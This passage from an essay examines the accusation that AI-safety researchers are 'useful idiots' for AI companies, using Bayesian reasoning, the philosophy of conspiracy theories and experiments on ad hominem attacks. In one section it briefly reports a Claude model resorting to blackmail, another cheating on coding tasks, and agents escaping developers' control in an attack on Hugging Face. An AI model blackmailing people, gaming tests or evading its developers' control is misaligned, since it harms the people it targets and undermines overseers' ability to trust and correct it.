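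The defence depends most on what Anthropic will do when safety becomes very expensive. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices, and wishes he were more confident that it would leave the race if that became the right choice. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but Tangermann cites a former employee who doubts that the trust "has any meaningful power".

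Karnofsky has said that if he ran such a company, he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act, and he declined to name a level of ability at which he would halt. This may be sensible, since a pause that everyone ignores achieves little. But it also means that a worried employee can always find a reason to stay for one more model. People who join AI companies for the sake of safety could write down in advance what would make them resign, and show it to someone outside the company.

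## What the cases share and whether the accusation can be tested

Marc Andreessen and many critics inside the field both say that sincere people who warn about AI have ended up helping AI companies, though the critics believe AI is dangerous and he does not. The table compares all eight cases, and its last column lists findings that should make an accuser less confident.

| Case | Alleged user | Claims made | Evidence offered | What would count against it |
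|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's essay | Executives who want a protected market | Benefit and use; he argues for falsity separately | Altman's request for licences; the big banks after 2008 | Big companies fighting strict rules; laws that burden only the largest firms |
| Hype and distraction critics | AI companies | Benefit; sometimes use or manufacture | The investment boom; executives' prominence in policy debates | Steady money and attention for present harms while extinction warnings increase |
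| LeCun and Ng | Makers of closed models | Benefit and use; Ng comes close to manufacture | Lobbying; competition from free models | The same companies opposing a bill that safety advocates helped write |
| Sacks and OpenAI | Rich donors; Elon Musk | Use; manufacture of public fear | Grant records; a court brief that supported Musk | Grantees who held the same views before the money came; funding records without Musk in them |
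| The China charge | The Chinese government | Benefit and use | Guests with official posts; similar slogans; banned ChatGPT accounts | Advocates insisting on limits for Chinese laboratories too |
| Coxon and METR | Effective altruists; would-be overseers of AI | Use | Old fellowships; friendships; a publicity firm | Emails showing that the firm arrived after Coxon resigned; METR findings that its allies dislike |
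| The companies' own warnings | AI companies | All four, depending on the critic | The timing of Amodei's essay and Anthropic's share sale | The same warnings from the same people before they had anything to sell |
| Critics inside the field | AI companies | Benefit, sometimes use; most reject falsity | Investments, recruits and training methods | Signs that the companies would have got these just as soon without the field |

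In most of these cases, somebody gains from the warnings, or plausibly could. There is much less evidence that whoever gains set out to use the researchers. Accusers usually point to a connection instead, such as a shared donor, a guest list or an old job.

The accusers also disagree about who is using whom. LeCun thought Max Tegmark was helping OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI subpoenaed Tegmark's institute because it suspected Musk was behind the company's critics. After the evening at the Capitol, others thought Tegmark was helping Beijing. One person can accidentally help several parties, but someone who helps OpenAI, its chief enemy Musk and the Chinese government is not a very useful tool for any of them.

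Critics inside the field make some of the claims that are easiest to check. According to *What just happened?*, an essay from that camp, the field hardly criticised AI companies until recently, and before ChatGPT there were very few discussions of its reluctance to do so. Anyone can test this by counting the relevant posts and papers from before November 2022.

### How the accusation protects itself

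An accuser can treat almost any response as further evidence. If a researcher denies being used, the accuser can call her naive. If she has no tie to any company, the accuser can say she is more useful because she looks independent. The accuser can also explain a company's support for a safety bill as an attempt to capture the regulator, and its opposition as a pretence.

Each of these replies could be correct in a particular case. People who have been duped don't know it, and companies do sometimes protest against rules they can live with. But accepting all four in advance makes the accusation impossible to disprove.

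Probability theory shows what is wrong with the pair about companies. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a company is using safety advocates, and a 50% chance that it will support their bill. Your 30% has to equal the average of your estimates after seeing support and after seeing opposition, weighted by how likely each is. If support would raise your estimate to 40%, opposition has to lower it to 20%. If both would raise it to 40%, your estimate should already be 40%.

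Two people can each make one of the two charges without contradicting themselves. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, while Legum thought the September remedies were too weak to matter. A reader who agrees with both should be able to describe a proposal from Anthropic to which neither objection would apply.

A researcher's denial is almost no evidence either way, because a dupe would deny being used, as would someone who had worked out the danger alone. When Coxon wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", Goertzel granted that it "wasn't entirely" one but still believed in an orchestrated campaign. That reading of the events is possible, but it means that nothing Coxon could have said would count in his favour.

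### What happens when the claim changes

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let M be the manufacture claim, that AI companies produced the warnings, and let E be the finding that people with no tie to those companies were worried early on. Then:

P(M given E) = P(E given M) × P(M) ÷ [P(E given M) × P(M) + P(E given not-M) × P(not-M)]

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. The manufacture claim starts with a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, early independent concern is unlikely, say 0.1, but still possible because a company might have revived an old fear that everyone else had forgotten. If the claim is false, early independent concern is very likely, say 0.9. Finding such concern therefore lowers the chance that the claim is true to 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7), or 0.03 ÷ 0.66, which is about 4.5%.

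The accuser can now concede that the companies didn't produce the warnings but claim that they are using the researchers without the researchers' knowledge. Early independent concern isn't evidence for or against this claim, because a company can exploit a worry that somebody else had first.

| Version of the claim | Starting chance | Chance of early independent concern if the claim is true | Same chance if the claim is false | Chance after finding it |
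|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies produced the warnings | 30% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Companies use the researchers without their knowing | 30% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |

The amended claim survives at 30%, but it no longer implies that the warnings are false. If companies had invented the danger, that would be a good reason to disbelieve in it, but we can't tell whether a danger is real from the fact that companies are exploiting it after other people described it. An accuser who retreats to the claim of exploitation and still tells legislators to ignore the warnings is drawing a conclusion that depends on companies having invented the danger.

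The finding in this example is real, since I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965. Someone could reasonably use 0.2 or 0.3 instead of 0.1, which would make the manufacture claim about 9% or 12.5% likely.

The philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano, quoted in *Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022), points out that a conspiratorial explanation can resist all new evidence only if it remains "so general that it makes no specific predictions". "Somebody is using them somehow" is that general, but evidence could refute a specific claim such as "This firm booked these interviews before the resignation".

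### When amending a theory is reasonable

Scientists also rescue theories by adding assumptions. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes how the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams calculated that an unseen planet could explain the discrepancy, and a year later astronomers observed the planet, now called Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

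Nobody could have told the good rescue from the bad one by its form. In both cases, though, Le Verrier said where to look.

Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to calculate how much such an assumption protects a belief. Suppose someone believes that a hidden sponsor pays a safety group, and adds an assumption about how well such sponsors hide their payments. An investigator then searches the records and finds nothing. If p is the probability the person gave the belief before the search, and q is the chance that the search would have found a real payment, the probability afterwards is p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq). The table gives four examples, again with invented numbers.

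| Belief in a hidden sponsor before the search | Chance that the search would find a real payment | Belief after it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 4% |
| 30% | 20% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |
| 90% | 20% | 88% |

Someone in the last row looks stubborn but has followed the rule correctly. Poth and Dolega apply the same reasoning to conspiracy theories and conclude that resisting contrary evidence isn't irrational in itself. During the Watergate scandal, people who suspected President Nixon had to assume that his officials' denials were part of a cover-up, and the White House tapes proved the suspicion right. Poth and Dolega think people are irrational when they fail, over the long run, to settle on beliefs well confirmed by the evidence.

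The two sides in the subpoena dispute could therefore reasonably disagree about what the empty result shows. Encode handed over nothing, so OpenAI's search had only a modest chance of finding money from Musk even if there was some. A full audit by someone both sides trusted would have a much better chance. An accuser who expects the audit to find nothing because the sponsor is too clever to be caught should say so before it starts.

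### What philosophers say about conspiracy theories

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society". Dentith and Keeley, in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, describe this as a tendency to explain historical events as the work of hidden plotters. Popper accepted that people conspire, but he thought that conspiracies rarely work out as planned and that most of what happens in a society is a side effect of what people were trying to do. One of his examples is a man who urgently wants to buy a house. He doesn't want house prices to rise, but he pushes them up slightly by entering the market.

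A homeowner down the street gains from this without planning it, and an AI company can gain from a frightened professor in the same way. Popper's point is a good reason not to infer the use claim from the benefit claim, but it doesn't rule out asking who gains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* includes that question among its criteria for believing such a theory.

Charles Pigden replied that Popper had refuted a view hardly anyone holds. According to Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, Pigden thought Popper's argument had no force against less extreme theories. Someone can suspect a publicity firm of planning a resignation without believing that conspirators control all of history.

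The most useful paper for judging the accusation is Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), which defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the actions of a small group working in secret. Keeley asked whether some of these theories could be dismissed without investigation, as David Hume had tried to dismiss miracles, and concluded that they couldn't. Every feature he could find in the bad theories, such as sinister aims and an official story to overturn, was also present in Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, which were real conspiracies.

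Keeley wrote that conspiracy theories were the only theories he knew of for which "evidence against them is actually construed as evidence in favor of them", but he didn't think this was their main fault. Reporters investigating Nixon had to allow that he might be hiding evidence, whereas a physicist can assume that neutrinos aren't trying to avoid detection. If the reporters had treated every denial as a refutation, they would have given up too early.

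He located the fault in growing distrust. His example is a theory that agents of one federal bureau knew of the plot to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and failed to stop it. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, and reporters didn't expose it, so the believer has to add both to the conspiracy. Each addition makes the theory harder to believe, and eventually the believer has no trustworthy source left for anything.

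The useful-idiot charge can expand to cover more people less visibly than a conspiracy theory can, because a dupe isn't an accomplice. Large plots tend to leak, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) adds that the lack of a leak counts against a theory once people have looked for one. But dupes have no secret to leak. When Hinton leaves Google, or AI researchers report their fears in a survey, the accuser can say that they have been fooled too, without claiming that any of them is lying.

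This still requires the accuser to distrust the judgement of a great many people on the subject they know best, including some who dislike the companies. The few people supposedly fooling them would still have to keep a secret, and the AI companies have not been good at keeping secrets. Kokotajlo and Coxon accused their former employers of recklessness, not of inventing the danger.

Philosophers have since disagreed about Keeley's question. Particularists hold that each conspiracy theory has to be judged on its own evidence. Dentith (2022) takes this view and counts Keeley, Pigden and Hagen as particularists too. Generalists think conspiracy theories are flawed as a class. Napolitano uses the term only for a way of holding a belief, so one person's suspicion of Anthropic could be a conspiracy theory while another person's suspicion, with the same content, was not. *Genuine Generalism* (2025)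 defines a conspiracy theory as a theory undermined by the testimony of people who know better.

That last definition is hard to apply to AI because the experts disagree. Hinton and Bengio think the danger is serious, LeCun doesn't, and the accusation is itself about whether some of these experts have been misled. It is also unclear which account is the official one. The theories Keeley considers bad all go against an official account, but in September 2026 the president of the United States was on the accusers' side.

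The particularists' advice to judge each claim on its own evidence is better for these cases. One can believe that Leading the Future's vendor used a fake news site, doubt that effective altruists planned Coxon's resignation, and reject the idea that AI companies invented the fear of extinction. The evidence differs in each case, and so does the amount of distrust needed to believe each claim.

### Bulverism and the proper use of motives

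C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, used the term "Bulverism" for explaining why people believe something without first showing that they are wrong. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who grew up convinced that he didn't need to refute arguments. At the age of five, Bulver had heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

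Lewis illustrated the problem with a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. You would have to check his sum to find out whether this is wishful thinking. In the extract printed by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis allows people to look for the psychological causes of a belief once they have shown that it is wrong.

Bulverism goes further than the genetic fallacy because a Bulverist assumes a belief is false and goes straight to explaining why someone holds it. A Bulverist also exempts his own beliefs from this kind of explanation. In a passage quoted by a reader of A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says that Bulverism attributes other people's beliefs to causes and our own to reasons.

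By this standard, Andreessen was wrong to question people's motives before he argued that AI has no goals, though he did make the argument. Some safety advocates have also been too interested in motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sorted the doubts about AI risk "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and hoped to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". They did answer the critics' arguments, but they should have dropped the aim of revealing motives, since they wrote later in the same paper that they couldn't in good faith say whether any sceptic had an ulterior motive.

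Lewis's rule works for sums because anyone can check them, but most of what we believe is harder to check. Keeley points out that hardly anyone has personally confirmed that the platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. We take other people's word for it, so it matters a great deal whether they are honest and whether they have something to gain.

A simple test of whether a speaker's motives matter is to imagine the claim coming from an anonymous source. If it would be just as convincing, the motives are irrelevant. This is true of a proof, or of an experiment that other people can repeat. If it would be much less convincing, the reader is relying on the speaker's testimony and should ask about motives. Readers rely on testimony when Coxon says that his colleagues privately fear for their lives, or when METR describes private data from Anthropic.

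Readers can only partly check expert forecasts. If Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, a reader can examine his reasons but not the decades of experience that also inform the number. It makes sense to check his arguments and ask whether people with different interests give similar numbers.

Motives can make testimony worthless, but they can't make it evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A reliable tester would call it dangerous nine times out of ten if it is, and one time out of ten if it isn't. If she calls it dangerous, your estimate should rise to about 69%. An employee who gets a bonus for raising the alarm would call it dangerous nine times out of ten whether or not it is, so his warning should leave your estimate at 20%, not lower it to 5%. People who conclude that AI must be safe because its makers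 profit from fear are mistakenly treating a worthless warning as evidence of safety.

Motives also affect which arguments reach us, for example when companies fund scholars whose opinions suit them. That is a reason to look for critics of those opinions, but a reader still has to judge each argument by checking it.

### Whether the warnings are unfalsifiable too

Some critics say that the warnings about AI are themselves untestable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the automation company Mechanize, make this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will have alien goals and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his colleagues ask for predictions about today's weaker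 systems, not proof from a hostile superintelligence, and they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none.

Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human, so these cases fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's good behavior reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

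The comparison is good but not quite fair. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would act friendly whether or not it was malicious, which is a sound reason not to change one's estimate of how likely malice is. Their argument would be self-sealing if they treated friendliness as a sign of malice, but they don't. They still need some other reason to raise the estimate, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for it. We trust the colleague with the cookies because we know a lot about people who bake for the office. The two sides disagree about how much we know about the motives of a trained network.

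The prediction in the book's title is falsifiable in principle, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. Nobody can run this test safely, so the useful evidence has to come from narrower claims about existing models. Safety researchers make many of these, and their findings aren't always frightening. METR, for example, judged the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low.

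Barnett and colleagues also make a testable claim. They expect developers to notice faults and fix them in successive versions, as engineers did with cars and planes. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after they wrote, supports the warning that developers can lose control of their agents, though it doesn't show that the agents had alien goals. If such incidents grew worse and developers couldn't stop them, Barnett and colleagues would have to reconsider.

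If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable, that is a serious objection to it, but not a sign that a company or government is behind it. Barnett and colleagues compare the theory to theology, and people hold theological beliefs without being paid to.

### When "conspiracy" is an unfair label

Defenders of AI safety can use the word "conspiracy" to avoid answering reasonable questions. Alexander describes cynics who allege a conspiracy to boost the companies' stocks, and some critics do allege that. But Tim Stretton objects to donors paying congressional staff, and Karpf objects to letting the leading company help set the pace for everyone. Neither objection requires a secret plan, so refuting every plot on Alexander's list would not answer them. By Keeley's definition, the benefit claim isn't a conspiracy theory, and the use claim is one only if the use is secret.

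Some secret campaigns are also real, including Build American AI's paid influencers and The Wire by Acutus. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) uses the term "epistemic forgeries" for fabricated signs of official authority that can fool experts as well as the public. It recommends that official explanations, too, be judged case by case. The Wire, a fake newsroom, closely resembles an epistemic forgery. Nathan Calvin and Tyler Johnston exposed it because they took a suspicion seriously enough to check it.

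A dispute inside the field in autumn 2026 shows that people can criticise a plan severely without alleging a plot. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the view that worried companies and employees must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do. He defends a fallback in case governments can't agree on a global pause. Under it, the leading companies that care about safety would pause together for as long as their lead lasted and use the time to make their most advanced AI safe. He complains that some newcomers think the fallback is "some kind of accelerationist plot".

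In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that Alexander's plan is functionally the same as openly racing to dominate AI, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side hurry to build dangerous AI first. He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager and describes the plan as a careful attempt to do right under bad incentives. However, his summary of the plan mentions the safety work but leaves out the joint pause, which makes the two plans look more alike than they are. Readers can check this by comparing his essay with Alexander's, without knowing what either man owns or who his friends are.

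## What the accusation does in debate and how its targets answer

Most legislators can quickly grasp that a researcher once took a billionaire's money, but few have time to compare two long essays on AI strategy. This may be one reason people keep making the useful-idiot charge, even when they have little evidence that anyone is using the researchers.

### Why the accusation is effective

An accuser who questions a speaker's ties no longer has to discuss whether AI is dangerous. Jacob Coxon warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Goertzel responded with a history of Coxon's fellowships and contacts. To answer, Coxon would have to talk about himself too. Anyone can understand a $20,000 scholarship without the long study needed to judge whether engineers can control a new model.

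Calling someone sincere but mistaken also sounds fairer than calling them a liar. LeCun told Hinton that he was "inadvertently helping" companies protect their business, which was more polite than accusing a fellow Turing Award winner of fraud. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* discusses the hypothesis that people find a personal attack less unreasonable when it resembles a legitimate question about the speaker's authority, which fits this case. But LeCun's version also questions Hinton's understanding of AI, which an accusation of lying would not.

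The accusation also lets critics on the left and right tell legislators to ignore safety researchers for opposite reasons. A critic on the right can believe that the researchers are helping the government take over an industry, and a critic on the left can believe that they are helping the industry take over the government. A former Biden official, quoted by Transformer, said Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the left-wing senator, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

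People may also decide that speaking isn't worth the trouble. After OpenAI's subpoenas, Tyler Johnston couldn't find an insurer who would sell him legal cover. A young researcher who has watched strangers dig through Coxon's past might leave the next warning to a colleague with more savings. Researchers with rich backers can best afford to keep talking, so the accusation could silence the independent people accusers say they would rather hear from.

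### Experiments on attacks against scientists

Psychologists have measured how such attacks affect belief in scientific claims. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 American college students and then 199 American adults a questionnaire with 24 claims. Half of the claims only served to hide the purpose of the study. Of the other twelve, each participant read six without an attack and six followed by an attack, with a different kind of attack each time. The researchers chose invented or obscure claims so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions about them.

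Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge whether the claim was true, whatever they thought of the scientist. The table shows how far support fell below the average for the same claim without an attack. The examples concern a Dr Martinez, who said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

| Attack | What participants read | Fall among students | Fall among adults |
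|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fraud in this research | He made up some of his data on the powder | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fraud in earlier research | He made up some data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Poor education | His university had very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
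| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field thought him sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The drops in confidence after allegations of poor education and sloppiness were too small to distinguish from chance, and the other four drops did not differ significantly from one another. People lost about as much confidence in the claim when they heard about a consulting fee as when they heard about a missing control group. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than an attack on the scientist alone.

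The participants weren't necessarily foolish, since they knew nothing about the foot powder except what Dr Martinez had said, and a paid consultant deserves less trust than an independent scientist. But his study had no control group, so it gave them hardly any reason to believe him, and one might have expected that flaw to matter more.

These results suggest that the useful-idiot charge is weak on its own. Calling a researcher a dupe mostly attacks her judgement, and attacks on competence had almost no effect. An accuser who wants to change minds would do better to say that someone is paying her. That may be why accusers so often switch between the two charges, as Andreessen did when he went from describing sincere believers to describing people "paid to be doomers".

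In a blog post about the study, Barnes and his co-authors asked other researchers to look for the same effect with different methods. The closest follow-up, Gierth and Bromme's *Attacking science on social media* (2020), found less of an effect. Gierth and Bromme showed Facebook posts about research on homeopathy, vaccines, genetically modified food and crime by refugees to 144 people and then another 160, mostly German students. Under each post, a comment attacked the researchers' motives, competence or methods, or said the subject was too complex for such a claim.

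In both experiments, participants rated the researchers' integrity lowest after a comment about motives, though each time the difference was statistically clear against only one other kind of comment. The kind of comment didn't affect how they rated the researchers' expertise or how much they agreed with the claim. Their existing views on the subject mattered far more. Every participant saw a critical comment, so all four kinds may have reduced agreement by the same amount.

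Participants were also more willing to accept a comment about motives when the subject was vaccines or homeopathy than when it was refugees or modified food. Gierth and Bromme suggest this was because Germans had heard a lot about the drug industry's influence. If they are right, people who already distrust technology companies will be quicker to believe that those companies are behind warnings about AI.

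In an experiment reported in *How Politicians’ Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions* (2023), Egelhofer found that accusing scientists of outright lying had limited effects. The 548 Austrian participants saw the Twitter page of an invented politician who shared two news stories about research. In one version he added remarks such as "it is hardly news that scientists lie". Only people with strongly anti-elitist views believed the research less, and they also found the politician more trustworthy and authentic. Egelhofer acknowledges that the sample was rather small for comparing different kinds of people. Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder ran a later experiment with 1,246 people, reported in *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*. They found that abusive comments reduced trust in the scientists under attack but not in scientists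 generally or in scientific information.

Attacks on an AI researcher's motives can probably hurt her reputation. They can probably also make her claim less believable to listeners who have no opinion yet, such as those first hearing that a model cheated on a coding test. They may do less to change minds about human extinction, because many people had already taken a side by late 2026.

None of these experiments used a claim about AI, and none told participants that a scientist was honest but serving someone else's purposes. Barnes and colleagues presented each attack as a fact and gave the scientist no chance to reply. The experiments also did not measure what happens when legislators hear the same accusation for three years.

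### How the accused reply

People accused of being useful idiots have several possible replies, and each can answer only some of the four claims.

| Reply | Claim it can help to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing and diversifying funds | Use | A company can exploit warnings it never paid for |
| Refusing company money | Use | Friendships and donors' investments remain |
| Pointing to a personal sacrifice | None | Most accusers already accept that the person is sincere |
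| Turning the charge on the accuser | None | Both sides may be serving someone |
| Admitting use while defending the warning | Falsity, if evidence about AI follows | Opponents can quote the admission alone |
| Making common cause with the industry's critics | Benefit | The new allies may not care about extinction |

The claim that concern about AI safety was manufactured needs a different answer, based on dates. I. J. Good's 1965 description of self-improving machines is stronger evidence against it than any list of donors.

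Disclosing donors lets outsiders check part of the claim that a group is being used, but it can also make people trust the group less. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people trusted researchers less after learning that industry had funded them. A group that hides its donors avoids this loss of trust unless someone finds out, so voluntary disclosure puts more honest groups at a disadvantage.

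Besley and colleagues also tested whether adding other partners to a study makes up for including an industry partner. In two experiments, 526 and then 627 Americans read about a planned study of food and health whose partners were some combination of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit. Including Kellogg's lowered the partnership's fairness rating by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.73 in the second. Including the non-profit raised it by only 0.41 and 0.27, and the university and the agency made no significant difference. In a third study, one participant wrote that Kellogg's interest would make the results "completely invalid in my eyes".

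A safety group might therefore gain more trust by refusing an AI company's money than by adding other donors. However, Besley and colleagues asked only how fair the partnerships looked and how much people would rely on the partnerships' research. A group that takes no money can still depend on a company for access to its unreleased models. Refusing money now also can't change how the companies began. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher quoted by Transformer, imagined that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. In that case, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong."

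Personal sacrifice is good evidence against a charge of lying, but Goertzel had already accepted that Coxon's fear was heartfelt. A sacrifice may not impress the public much either. In *Values in environmental research*, people tended to trust a scientist less when her conclusion matched values she had stated. This happened in three of four groups in the first experiment, while a conclusion against those values reduced trust in only one. A second experiment gave weaker support. An effective altruist who gives up shares to warn about AI acts against her financial interests but in line with her values. An engineer who had hoped to prove AI safe but changed her mind might be more convincing, even if she gave up nothing.

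### Turning the charge around

People accused of being tools often reply that their accusers are the real tools. AI ethics scholars said that safety advocates were distracting legislators from present harms. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety camp, answered that such infighting was "playing right into Big Tech's hands". It counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. It also noted that Meta's Nick Clegg had urged people to focus on current problems rather than "speculative future risks", and suggested that Meta welcomed the quarrel because it might prevent any regulation.

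Both charges could be true. Meta may have gained from the quarrel while OpenAI gained from the extinction warnings. A legislator who knew that both companies had gained still wouldn't know whether advanced AI is dangerous, or whether OpenAI had deliberately used anyone. The charges about money could also both be true. Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", and Johnston says such charges apply equally to the accusers. If Johnston is right, Andreessen is a hypocrite, but the donors might still have too much influence.

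The tactic may also persuade fewer people than its users hope. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with just over 100 people each. Participants read 16 short news stories in which a scientist made a claim and another expert disputed it. In some stories the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that the finding might hurt.

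Students trusted the original scientist slightly more when the critic had such an interest (an average of 6.32 out of 10, against 6.05), and they also believed the claim slightly more. The two groups from outside the university showed neither effect. One of these groups also rated the critic, and trusted him less if he had an interest (3.96 against 4.95), but still didn't believe the scientist any more. So the accused may damage the accuser's credibility without helping their own case.

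All three groups trusted the scientist more, and believed the claim more, when the critic was an expert in some other field. An AI researcher might therefore do better to point out her accuser's lack of expertise than his funding, though this won't work against LeCun, who is an AI expert himself. The stories dealt with uncontroversial subjects, such as how high swifts fly on moonlit nights, and people may react differently when they have already taken a side.

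### Admitting use and finding allies

A researcher can also concede that a company gains from her warning, or even exploits it, and still defend the warning. Valerie Curtis did something similar when she listed what soap makers would earn from handwashing campaigns. She could be open about this because the case for handwashing rested on evidence about disease. An AI researcher could similarly say that Anthropic benefits from her findings and then describe the experiment that produced them.

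This reply does more than any other in the table to return the discussion to whether AI is dangerous. It also suits a field in which some insiders understand why outsiders are suspicious. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in a survey quoted by Transformer that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust people's stated motives when these "lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". But an opponent can repeat the reply's admission and leave out the experiment. The researcher also needs strong evidence, which is much harder to get about human extinction than about diarrhoea.

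Other advocates are looking for allies among the industry's critics. In February 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met Bernie Sanders in Berkeley. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says hundreds of people will come to a protest about jobs, surveillance and data centres, but not because rich technologists talk about extinction. If safety advocates help win rules that cost AI companies a lot of money, it becomes harder to argue that this advocacy benefits the companies.

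The allies may want different things, though. According to Transformer, Leicht worries that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints will drop its demands about extinction, and that popular policies, such as a halt on data centres, aren't always good ones. Angry language is another risk. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted those words.

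An alliance with Sanders may reassure people who think safety advocates work for Anthropic, but people who think the advocates work for the left will see it as proof. Leicht recommends that safety advocates make a deal with the technology investors and officials around David Sacks, and prove these detractors wrong instead of trying to defeat them. Taking that advice would give critics on the left a new reason to call the advocates tools of the industry.
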